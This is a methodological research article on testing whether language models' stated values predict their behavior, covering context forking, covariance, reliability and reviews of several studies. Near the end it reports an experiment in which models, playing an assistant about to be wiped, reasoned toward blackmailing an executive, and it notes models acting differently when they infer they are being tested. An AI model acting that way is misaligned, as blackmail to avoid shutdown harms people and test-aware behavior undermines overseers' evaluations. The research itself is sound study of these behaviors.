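Agreement can also fall while the gap between the two rates narrows. In the behavior-first branches, 80% of statements endorse candor and 60% of feedback is candid, so the gap is 20 points instead of 30. But unrelated replies at those rates would agree in 56% of pairs, slightly less than the 58% in fresh contexts. Researchers who report agreement should therefore also report both rates.

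### Splitting the covariance

Covariance measures whether two scores tend to be above or below their averages together. In the elicitation-first runs, it is 0.72 - 0.9 × 0.78, or 0.018. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.14.

With many starting states, the covariance has two parts. Let v(S) be the share of statements that endorse candor from a particular starting state, and b(S) the share of feedback that is candid, both for the kind of pair under study. Then:

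```
Cov(V,B)  = E[VB] - E[V] E[B]                        definition
E[VB | S] = v(S) b(S) + Cov(V,B | S)                 same definition within one S
E[VB]     = E[v(S) b(S)] + E[Cov(V,B | S)]           average over starting states
Cov(V,B)  = Cov(v(S), b(S)) + E[Cov(V,B | S)]        subtract E[V] E[B]
```

The first term is positive if starting states that produce more endorsements also produce more candid feedback. The second is positive if, among runs from the same starting state, the ones with an endorsement tend to have more candid feedback. In fresh-context pairs, the second term is zero because the model draws the two replies independently. (This assumes that the two branches don't share random numbers.)

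Suppose the prompt describes users as wanting blunt advice in half of the starting states and as needing encouragement in the other half. In fresh contexts, the rates of endorsement and candid feedback are 95% and 80% with the blunt prompt, and 85% and 40% with the encouraging prompt. The averages are still 90% and 60%, but both rates are now higher with the blunt prompt. The first term is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and agreement is 60% instead of 58%.

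The running example has only one starting state, so its first term is zero. Fresh-context pairs from that state can't show whether the model's statements predict its behavior, no matter how many the researcher collects. To test that, the researcher must vary something both replies share, such as the system prompt, the topic or the model.

The value question can also change the first term. If the question raised candid feedback to 85% under both prompts, b(S) would no longer vary and the first term would be zero in elicitation-first pairs. Subtracting the fresh-context covariance from the same-context covariance therefore doesn't isolate the second term. To estimate that term, a researcher can run the elicitation-first branch several times from each state and calculate the covariance within each state.

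### How few draws hide a real relationship

In the example with two prompts, the prompt with the higher rate of endorsement also has the higher rate of candid feedback, so the two rates are perfectly correlated across prompts. But the correlation across individual fresh-context pairs is only 0.07, because most of the variation between single replies is sampling noise.

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, here between starting states. Suppose a behavior rate averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 10 points across states, which is a variance of 0.01. The variance of a single reply around its state's rate then averages 0.24, and taking the mean of K draws divides that by K:

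```
reliability          = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24 / K)
observed correlation = true correlation x sqrt(reliability of V x reliability of B)
```

If the statements vary in the same way and the true correlation between the rates is 0.8, the researcher can expect these results:

| Draws of each measure per starting state | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
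| 100 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With one draw per state, the researcher would need about 7,700 states for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. With 25 draws per state, they would need only about 45 states, or 1,125 draws of each measure. Repeated draws help because measuring a correlation between rates requires a reasonable estimate of each state's rate, whereas estimating average carryover does not.

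Sampling noise doesn't hide direct influence in the same way, because in a same-context pair the feedback follows the answer the model gave. Suppose a researcher draws each pair once and finds a correlation of 0.4 in same-context pairs and 0.03 in fresh-context pairs. The 0.4 would be good evidence that something in the shared conversation connects the replies. But the 0.03 would not show that the model's statements and behavior are otherwise unrelated, since noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to that level. Repeating each measurement and correlating the original scores with the repeated ones would show how much noise there is.

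### What changed when the contexts were separated

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair on four tasks with 11 models. In the risk-taking task, each model chose how many of 32 cards to flip in each of 20 rounds, and was told that a loss card would wipe out the round's gains. In the sycophancy task, it judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged them again after a user suggested the opposite answer. In the honesty task, it answered 30 knowledge questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again when shown its answer. In the implicit bias task, it sorted words such as "gentle" and "hostile" between two social groups.

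In the questionnaire, the model used a 1-to-7 scale to rate 13 statements about a named strategy, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, one for each strategy. For risk-taking, the strategies were loss-averse and gain-seeking. The researchers either put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation or sent them as separate requests.

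They repeated this under 27 settings, one for each combination of three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds. With two strategies, that gave about 54 observations per model and task. They calculated the correlation between ratings and behavior within each model, then pooled the results across models. They used ratings of intention for three tasks and ratings of whether the strategy was a good one for the honesty task.

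They also checked how consistent each measure was by correlating its scores from the shared conversations with its scores from matching separate ones:

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of statements | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | -0.07 | +0.59 | -0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
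| Implicit bias | -0.59 | -0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The drop was statistically significant for sycophancy and honesty but not for the other two tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations in separate conversations. The other nine models' correlations were near zero or negative.

For sycophancy, the statements were fairly consistent across the two arrangements, but behavior in one did not predict behavior in the other. On average, the models gave way to the user 55% of the time when they judged the dilemmas with no questionnaire in the context, 43% after the questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and 0% after the one about independent judgment. Even a broad personality questionnaire that named no strategy lowered the rate to 17%.

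Risk-taking also changed. The models flipped an average of 8.9 cards with no questionnaire, 8.1 after the loss-averse version, 18.9 after the gain-seeking version, and 13.2 after the personality questionnaire.

### How to interpret the correlations

In the shared conversation, the model could see its own ratings and the 13 questionnaire statements, which named a strategy. The separate task included neither the ratings nor any mention of a strategy. The fall from +0.47 to -0.07 therefore shows the combined effect of removing the ratings and the wording of the questionnaire.

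The scoring also affects the correlations, because the researchers scored behavior by how well it fitted the strategy in the questionnaire. The same behavior could score high for one strategy and low for the other. In the implicit bias task, the models sorted words in line with stereotypes in almost every condition, which fits "fast intuitive categorisation" and conflicts with "unbiased categorisation". A model that agrees more with the statements about unbiased sorting will therefore have a negative correlation, even if its ratings and its sorting are unrelated from one run to the next.

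In an appendix, the researchers check for this by taking the difference in ratings between the two strategies for each setting and correlating it with the difference in behavior. In the shared conversations, the correlation for implicit bias changed from -0.59 to +0.16, the one for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to -0.02, and the one for risk-taking rose from +0.22 to +0.46. The check doesn't suit honesty, because its two strategies aren't opposites. The sycophancy correlation therefore comes mostly from the contrast between the two questionnaires. Risk-taking, which has the weakest correlation in the table, has the best evidence that stronger stated intentions go with larger changes in behavior.

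The starting states also had little chance to differ across the 27 settings, because temperature and seed add nothing to the context and the three system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant." and "Respond to instructions." A low correlation across these settings is weak evidence about what would happen in contexts that differed more, such as a long conversation about honesty and one about flattery.

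Each setting ran once per strategy, although the behavior scores averaged over many rounds or questions. The questionnaire always came first, so its context was the same in both arrangements, and the consistency of the statements is a retest correlation. For risk-taking, that correlation was only 0.23. With statements that noisy, we would not expect their correlation with behavior to exceed about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23), even if the behavior scores had no noise.

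Kocielnik and colleagues then tried more varied contexts, replacing the settings with 30 short personas, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". The models' statements became more consistent between the two arrangements. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for stated intentions, and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness, one of the personality traits.

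However, the statements did not become better predictors of behavior. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy moved from -0.07 to +0.09, the one for honesty fell from +0.53 to +0.38, and the other two hardly changed. None of the nine models without a positive correlation gained one. In the covariance formula, the personas made v(S) vary more reliably, but b(S) didn't vary with it. That may be partly because the researchers chose personas that differed in wording, regardless of whether they were relevant to risk or sycophancy. For example, there is no obvious reason for a model playing a discus thrower to give way to users more or less often than one playing a bus driver.

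Other work has found that questionnaires predict behavior poorly. *The Personality Illusion*, an earlier study of 18 models, found that self-reports on human personality questionnaires rarely predicted what the models did. To find out whether the human categories were the problem, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire built around language models' own behavior (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*). It did not predict behavior either.

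### Preferences that predict advice

Statements and behavior can match closely in fresh contexts. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. The researchers asked each model which entity it preferred in every possible pair from a list of 72. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to.

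The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across the five models. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, their allocations correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

In this study, the entity corresponds to the starting state. Every entity appeared in 71 pairs with five repetitions each, for a total of 355 comparisons for preference and another 355 for donation advice. Sampling noise therefore had little effect on the rankings. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly varied the sampling settings or a loosely related persona, so the two studies' correlations don't measure the same thing.

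Both questions also asked the model to choose between the same two names, so anything that makes a name attractive in a forced choice, such as being well known, would raise both scores. To reduce refusals, the researchers stated in the donation prompt that the decision was subjective, but they acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in the prompt that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64), one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On longer tasks with software tools, Slama and colleagues found no significant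 effect for any model, though they note the test was too small to detect small effects.

The correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a very small difference in accuracy, from 88.9% for that model's least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Averaging over so many questions removes most of the noise, so even a tiny effect can produce a large correlation. A researcher should therefore report how much the behavior changes as well as how closely it tracks the statements.

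### Does agreement in fresh contexts imply a shared cause?

Slama and colleagues point out that their correlations don't establish that preferences caused the advice. They suggest testing this by changing the context or the model's internal activity. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity while it processes text.

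The researchers added the same direction while a model answered a questionnaire and, in a separate context, while it did a gambling task. The questionnaire could not influence the task, and reading the answer probabilities directly avoided sampling noise. If a single internal disposition controlled both, a direction that made the model describe itself as a risk-taker should also have made it take more risks.

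Whether it did depended on how the researchers had derived the direction. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than those of random directions:

| Source of the direction | Changed self-reports | Changed behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a gambling task | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
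| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

The directions based on instructions seemed to affect both. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also contains a cue to pick larger numbers. When the researchers removed the parts of each direction associated with such cues, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained. The directions based on the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on a second gambling task.

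The researchers then combined a direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-reports. The two measures moved together in 91% of cases, even though the two influences were largely separate. When the researchers reversed the self-report part, the measures moved opposite ways in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

This limits what a researcher can conclude from fresh-context pairs. Suppose some starting states contain the system prompt "You value honesty. Point out the weaknesses in users' plans." The prompt's first sentence might make the model endorse candor more often, and its second might make the model give more candid feedback. The first term of the covariance would then be positive, even if neither sentence affected both measures. The researcher could test for this by running the branches with each sentence alone.

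Statements and behavior may sometimes have a common cause, but Kocielnik, Song and colleagues show that a change inside the model can affect one without the other, which is hard to establish from prompts and replies alone. They studied only risk-taking in single decisions, and artificial directions may not resemble the differences between ordinary contexts.

### Which pair suits which question

The choice depends on whether the first measurement would be present in the situation the researcher wants to predict:

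| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Do the model's answers in a values test predict the feedback it gives users who never ask about values? | Fresh-context pairs from many starting states, with repeated draws from each |
| After telling a user that it values candor, how often does the model give that user candid feedback? | Elicitation-first pairs |
| After giving feedback, does the model describe its values in a way that fits the feedback? | Behavior-first pairs |
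| Does the particular answer affect the feedback? | Elicitation-first pairs, compared within each starting state |

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict how a model will behave in use. This is sensible for sycophancy tests, because few users give a model a questionnaire about independent judgment before asking for its opinion.

A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the models that endorse candor more often also give candid feedback more often. The model then replaces the starting state in the formula, and the result can differ from a comparison within one model. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, broad personality scores predicted almost nothing across settings within a model, but models with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks on average. That result is weak evidence because it comes from 11 models and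 was one of eight such comparisons, and another of the eight was significant in the opposite direction to the prediction.

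## Which part of the first measurement changes the second?

In the running example, asking about candor first raises the share of candid feedback from 60% to 78%. By the time the model writes the feedback, its context contains both the researcher's question and its own answer, and either could have caused the rise. In the behavior-first branches, the context contains feedback the model has written, so having acted may change its later statement. Researchers have to fork the conversation at more than one point to separate the effects of being asked, of giving a particular answer and of having acted.

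### Forking twice

In a two-level fork, the researcher samples many answers to the value question, saves the context after each one, and then samples many pieces of feedback from each saved context:

```
S -- value question --+-- answer 1 --+-- feedback
                      |              +-- feedback
                      |
                      +-- answer 2 --+-- feedback
                                     +-- feedback
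```

In the running example, feedback is candid 80% of the time after the 90% of answers that endorse candor, and 60% of the time after the rest:

```
0.9 x 80% + 0.1 x 60% = 78%
```

A split like this would be hard to interpret with people, because those who say they value candor may already have been more candid. But a model's answers from a single S differ only because of sampling noise, so chance assigns an answer to each run, as in a randomized experiment. The answer can affect the feedback only through text that stays in the context, including any reasoning the service keeps. So if the 20-point difference persists with more runs, what the model wrote caused it.

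The effect comes from the whole answer, though, and endorsing candor may be only part of the cause. Some answers might also promise to point out the flaws in a plan, or be longer. By sampling many continuations from each answer, the researcher can see which answers lead to the most candid feedback and look for what those answers have in common.

The two-level fork also gives a more precise estimate. Only 20 of the 200 elicitation-first runs lacked an endorsement, so the interval for the 20-point difference ran from about -2 to +42. The researcher could instead draw about 500 of these short answers, keep 50 with an endorsement and 50 without, and continue each one 20 times. If answers of the same kind typically differ by 10 points in how often they lead to candid feedback, the interval shrinks to about 14 to 26 points. To estimate the overall rate, the researcher would still weight answers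 with and without an endorsement 90 to 10.

Splitting the runs by answer doesn't isolate the effect of being asked, because every run that contains the question also contains an answer. Feedback after the non-endorsing answers is candid 60% of the time, the same as in the isolated branches. The question may have no effect, or it could, for example, have raised the rate by 6 points while a non-endorsing answer lowered it by 6. Moving the measurements to separate sessions, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, removes the question and the answer together, so it can't separate their effects either.

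The researcher needs another set of branches that keep the question but hide the answer. Suppose 66% of the feedback in these branches is candid. The 18 points of carryover would then divide as follows:

```
being asked            = 66 - 60 = +6
seeing its own answer  = 78 - 66 = +12
```

The 12 points are an average of +14 after an endorsement and -6 after any other answer.

### Being asked

Martorell and Bianchi measured how a question affects a model before the model answers. They used eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights and generated 100 conversations with each, on topics such as repairing a faucet or planning a move. In the side branches described earlier, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity.

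They tracked the same four states with probes, which turn a model's internal activity into a score. To build the happiness probe, they had the model answer about 20 neutral questions under instructions to be happy, and again under instructions to be sad. The difference in average internal activity between the two cases gave them a direction, and the score is how far the model's activity lies along it. To check the probes, they pushed the activity one way or the other along each direction while the model wrote replies. Another model then judged which of two replies was meant to be happier, more focused and so on, with a median accuracy of 82%.

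The researchers then compared the score at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with the score at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The model had not yet written its rating, so the rating can't have caused the shift. A question about the length of the previous reply produced the same median shift, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

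The format of the questions may explain much of the effect. Every question required the model to output only a number, which is quite different from explaining how to fix a faucet. Scores after the rating question typically varied only a fifth as much as scores at the start of ordinary replies. Scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the score after the rating question and the score at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12. The model's internal activity therefore seems to have depended less on the conversation when it had to produce a number. Asking a question that allows a full-sentence reply would help show whether the format was responsible.

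A shift in a probe score also doesn't establish a change in behavior. Because the researchers dropped each question before continuing, the experiment doesn't show whether the question would have affected later replies. Martorell and Bianchi cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which asking for a confidence rating in the same prompt as a multiple-choice question barely changed the answer probabilities. A large internal shift may therefore occur with little change in the answer.

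The results may not carry over to larger models. The shift became slightly smaller as model size increased, by 0.28 standard deviations for each doubling in size in the Llama family and 0.11 in the Gemma family. All eight models were also compressed to save memory, and each state had only one wording of the question.

### The answer the model gave

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's first answer affects its second by asking the same question twice and sometimes hiding the first answer. For example, they asked whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The second prompt repeated this exchange and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

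The second prompt also described advice from another, fictional language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx", and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as one of six values from 50% to 100%. With the first answer either shown or hidden, this made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each.

Gemma changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. The effect depended on the advice:

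| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None ("xx") | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | Near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is an inference from the other figures in its column. It is the baseline because the model's context contains neither its earlier answer nor new information about the question, so any changes come from sampling noise and small differences in prompt wording. Without this baseline, a researcher might attribute every change after disagreeing advice to the advice.

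When Gemma could see its initial answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer in 12,000 trials. Seeing the answer also made it more confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final confidence was 0.21 higher than its initial confidence justified, although it had received no new information. When the answer was hidden, the discrepancy was only 0.001.

Researchers can't run this experiment on people because people usually remember what they have just answered. Asking them how confident they are gives them something else to remember. Kumaran and colleagues read the model's confidence from the probabilities of the two options, so they could measure it without adding anything to the context.

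They also tested several explanations for the effect, including that the model simply copied the visible answer. In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, they replaced its answer with the wrong one, and the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time. When the model saw its own correct answer, it changed that answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question to decide.

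The model might also have given more weight to text in its context than to knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was in the context. The effect was about the same size, with changes in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. In that condition, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A visible first answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change the answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

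*Who Flips?* (2026) also presented seven models with a counterargument to their answer, either anonymously or with a statement that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session. Attributing the argument to the model raised the share of changed answers in all seven, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

To apply this method to the candor question, the researcher would need a placeholder for the model's answer, and the placeholder can have its own effect. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that "xx" had replaced its original answer, so the hidden condition differed from one in which the model had never answered. The placeholder's length may matter less. Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or enough repetitions to match the original length. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two, average scores rose by 0.069 with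 the short version and 0.068 with the long one.

The effect on feedback could be much smaller than the one Kumaran and colleagues found. Their model answered the same question twice, so it was obvious whether it had kept its answer. In feedback, a model can praise the good parts of a weak plan without contradicting an earlier statement that it values candor.

Models also don't always need their earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of users' messages in real conversations were self-contained. Replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its responses unchanged. A request for feedback on a business plan is self-contained, but the feedback could still become franker without changing in quality.

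### Having acted

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing an essay changed the views GPT-4o later expressed. They adapted a standard psychology experiment in which people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. People often move toward the position they argued for, mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a view that conflicts with one's behavior.

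GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin, or about the normal distribution as a control. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, including questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia. In the prompt, the researchers called the ratings an "unrelated task" and told the model not to base them on the essay. They forked the conversation for each rating by editing the previous question in ChatGPT and running it again, so no rating could influence another.

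The main study had six conditions with 150 runs each. In half of them, the prompt told the model that it could "freely choose" which side to argue, but added that the researchers already had some essays for one side and needed more for the other. In the rest, the prompt insisted on a particular essay. The table gives the average change in the overall rating compared with the control essay, in standard deviations:

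| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | -0.81 | -1.09 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice made the changes about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues see this as evidence of a humanlike drive for consistency and suggest that the model has some functional counterpart to a sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Lehr acknowledges that positive text about Putin in the context could make later text more positive. The article argues that this can't explain the "much larger" effects when the model had a choice. But the change without a choice was still about three-quarters as large, whereas people ordered to write an essay usually change their views little or not at all.

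To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and other qualities. Adjusting for Claude's ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect. GPT-4o's ratings had also varied between days and accounts in pilot studies, so the researchers ran one conversation from each condition on the same day and in the same account, then repeated this 150 times.

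However, the prompts differed in more than the offer of a choice. The choice version explained which essays the researchers needed, while the other version gave no reason and included the words "I insist". An order might make the model treat the essay as an exercise with no bearing on its own views. A closer comparison would change only one sentence between the prompts, which would say either that the model may choose the side or that a coin toss has decided it.

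Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) challenged this interpretation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first, smaller study three times and added conditions in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay whether the model or the user had written it. This happened in the chat interface, through the API, and when a single message contained the whole exchange with each author labelled. They argue that all text in the context influences the output, so explaining the results doesn't require anything like a self.

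Lehr and colleagues respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described behavior that mimics dissonance and had said it does not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

The experiments by Cummins and colleagues show that a model's ratings can change even when it hasn't written an essay, but they don't rule out an additional effect from writing one. A researcher could measure that effect by giving the model the same essay once as its own work and once as the user's, and comparing how much its ratings change. Cummins and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison between free choice and orders, which is the main evidence for the original claim. Their argument that the model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's seems too strong as a general claim, since Gemma treated an answer differently when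 the prompt attributed it to another model.

In a related test, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to play the participants in simulated attitude-change experiments. Some of these actors followed rules based on a psychological theory, such as cognitive dissonance. A minimal actor without such rules showed no attitude change in any condition. This doesn't contradict the results with GPT-4o, because a model playing a person may not respond as it would when speaking for itself. But it suggests that language models don't change their expressed attitudes in every experiment of this kind.

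A two-level fork can also show how the model's feedback affects its statements about candor. In the running example, endorsement falls from 90% to 80% when the feedback comes first. Suppose the researcher samples many pieces of feedback, asks the value question repeatedly after each, and finds that the model endorses candor 90% of the time after candid feedback and 65% of the time after the rest:

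```
0.6 x 90% + 0.4 x 65% = 80%
```

The whole drop would then come from the runs in which the model had not been candid, as though it were describing itself to match what it had just done. To test whether writing the feedback matters, the researcher could put the same text in a user message, present it as a colleague's work, and ask the value question again. If endorsement still fell to 65% after the evasive feedback, reading the feedback would be enough to explain the drop.

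### Separating the explanations

Knowing that the question or the answer changed the feedback doesn't explain why it did. Four explanations could account for the rise in candor:

- **Consistency with visible text:** The model tends to write feedback that fits the answer it can see in its context.
- **The question as an instruction:** The model takes the question as a hint that the user wants candor. Lehr and colleagues worried about a similar problem, that GPT-4o might infer from the request for a positive essay that they liked Putin, and give ratings to please them. This was why they called the ratings an unrelated task.
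- **Inferring a test:** A question about values makes the model behave as it thinks an evaluator would want.
- **A changed topic:** The conversation is now about candor, which makes frank language more likely even if nobody has requested it.

There is some evidence that models respond to signs that they are being tested. Chupilkin found that telling models they were being tested made them less willing to start a war. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* found that models gave different answers when they could recognize the questionnaire. The o1 model's score on AUDIT, a questionnaire about alcohol use, started in the hazardous range and fell when the questionnaire was recognizable. GPT-4o models' AUDIT scores changed little or rose, but their scores on mental health questionnaires changed a lot. If models infer that they are being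 tested, one could therefore become more candid and another more encouraging, depending on which answer each treats as desirable.

The researcher can separate each pair of explanations by changing one part of the elicitation-first branch and checking whether feedback is still more candid than in the isolated branches:

| Explanations | Control | If the rise disappears | If the rise remains |
|---|---|---|---|
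| Consistency or instruction | Keep the question but hide the answer | Consistency | Instruction |
| Consistency or test | Look only at runs in which the model did not endorse candor | Consistency | Test |
| Consistency or topic | Replace the question and answer with a neutral passage about candor | Consistency | Topic |
| Instruction or test | Ask whether the model values tidiness | Instruction | Test |
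| Instruction or topic | Ask the model to translate "Do you value candor?" into French | Instruction | Topic |
| Test or topic | Ask whether the model values tidiness | Topic | Test |

Each row assumes that one of its two explanations is correct. The tidiness question, for example, removes both the instruction and the change of topic, so it can't separate their effects. If consistency matters, the researcher can also attribute the answer to another assistant, as Kumaran and colleagues did, to see whether the model is consistent with its own words or with any text in the context.

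In the running example, the rise disappears in the runs without an endorsement, which suggests that consistency causes it. But there are only 20 such runs, so the evidence is weak, and several explanations may be partly right. If 66% of feedback were candid with the answer hidden, consistency could account for 12 of the 18 points. The researcher could then ask about tidiness to see whether the other 6 arise because the model infers that it is being tested. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,000 runs in each set of branches, five times as many as in the original experiment.

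## Can the experimenter edit or write the earlier turns?

An experimenter can write a model's earlier turns, but the model may not respond to them as it would to turns it generated itself. In the running example, only one answer in ten fails to endorse candor, so comparing the effects of the two kinds of answer takes a lot of sampling. The experimenter could avoid sampling these answers by typing "Yes, I value candor" into the model's turn in half of the branches and "No, not especially" in the other half.

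Turns that the experimenter edits or writes would be off-policy. A turn is off-policy if someone other than the model wrote it, or if someone edited it or moved it there from another context. An on-policy turn is one the model produced from the context before it. The two-level fork uses only on-policy turns, because the researcher samples answers until enough of each kind appear and forks from those.

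Macar and colleagues use a slightly different criterion. They call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text. This fits how a model works, because it receives the text without any record of who typed it. If the researcher types an answer that the model also sampled word for word, the two branches have the same context, and the feedback is equally likely to be candid in both. Typing an answer causes problems only when its wording, content or formatting is unlikely for that model in that context.

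### Why selected answers can show cause and effect

In a two-level fork, each run's answer is sampled at random, and the feedback then depends only on the complete text, the weights and new random numbers. The researcher can therefore select answers of a certain kind without biasing the comparison, as long as they choose before looking at the feedback. If they chose answers that happened to precede candid feedback, even answers with no effect would appear to elicit it.

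This argument fails if the model also receives text that isn't in the saved messages, such as stored memory or hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning isn't a problem in the multi-step conversations that OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes, because the service discards it after each step.

Restarting from the visible text can also leave out reasoning the model would have had. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* told developers to return the reasoning unmodified while the model was using a tool. More recently, Anthropic has said that for some accounts and models, its service will return an error if a developer changes the system prompt, the tools or any message before an earlier block of reasoning. The developer can drop the block, but a researcher who drops reasoning from an edited branch should also drop it from the unedited one to keep the comparison fair.

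Answers selected for one feature may also differ in others. Suppose half of the endorsing answers also promise to point out flaws, and feedback is candid 90% of the time after those and 70% after the rest. The 80% rate after endorsements averages these two rates. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomize only whole texts, even when they want the effect of one feature. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) defines that effect as the result of changing the feature while keeping the text's other attributes the same. Selecting endorsements doesn't hold those attributes fixed, so the 80% is the rate of candid feedback after endorsements as this model usually writes them.

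Writing the answers gives the researcher more control, but *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a text toward one feature may change others, such as its tone. The researcher also has to choose a particular answer, and that choice can affect the result. Feedback might be candid 70% of the time after "Yes, I value candor," which contains no promise, and 90% of the time after a longer answer that does. Both rates differ from the 80% that follows the model's own mix of endorsements.

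### Inserted and resampled reasoning

Macar and colleagues compared inserted and resampled text in the written reasoning of four models. Each model played an AI assistant that learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to wipe the assistant that afternoon. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail, then resampled 100 times at each sentence to find which sentences mattered most.

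They then inserted new sentences at the five most influential points in each chain. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, or said something else that might discourage the model from blackmailing the executive or exposing him (whistleblowing). The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in different contexts. For comparison, they resampled the model at each point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

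They also checked the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table gives the share of sentences that had no effect by this measure, including results from a separate test on math problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
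| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The resampled sentences also had larger effects on the models' final actions. Off-policy sentences mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing nearly unchanged, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random points.

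The immediate effects differ less than the figures in the blackmail column. The models changed their plans after 67.4% of resampled sentences and after 62.0% to 64.7% of the others. Most of the gap came from sentences that a model acknowledged without changing its plan. On math problems, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections may depend less on context.

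Resampled sentences may also be more specific than handwritten ones. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to an idea the model had just proposed. A sentence that fits its context this closely might have a large effect whoever wrote it. The researchers also had an AI agent use token probabilities to write more probable sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones.

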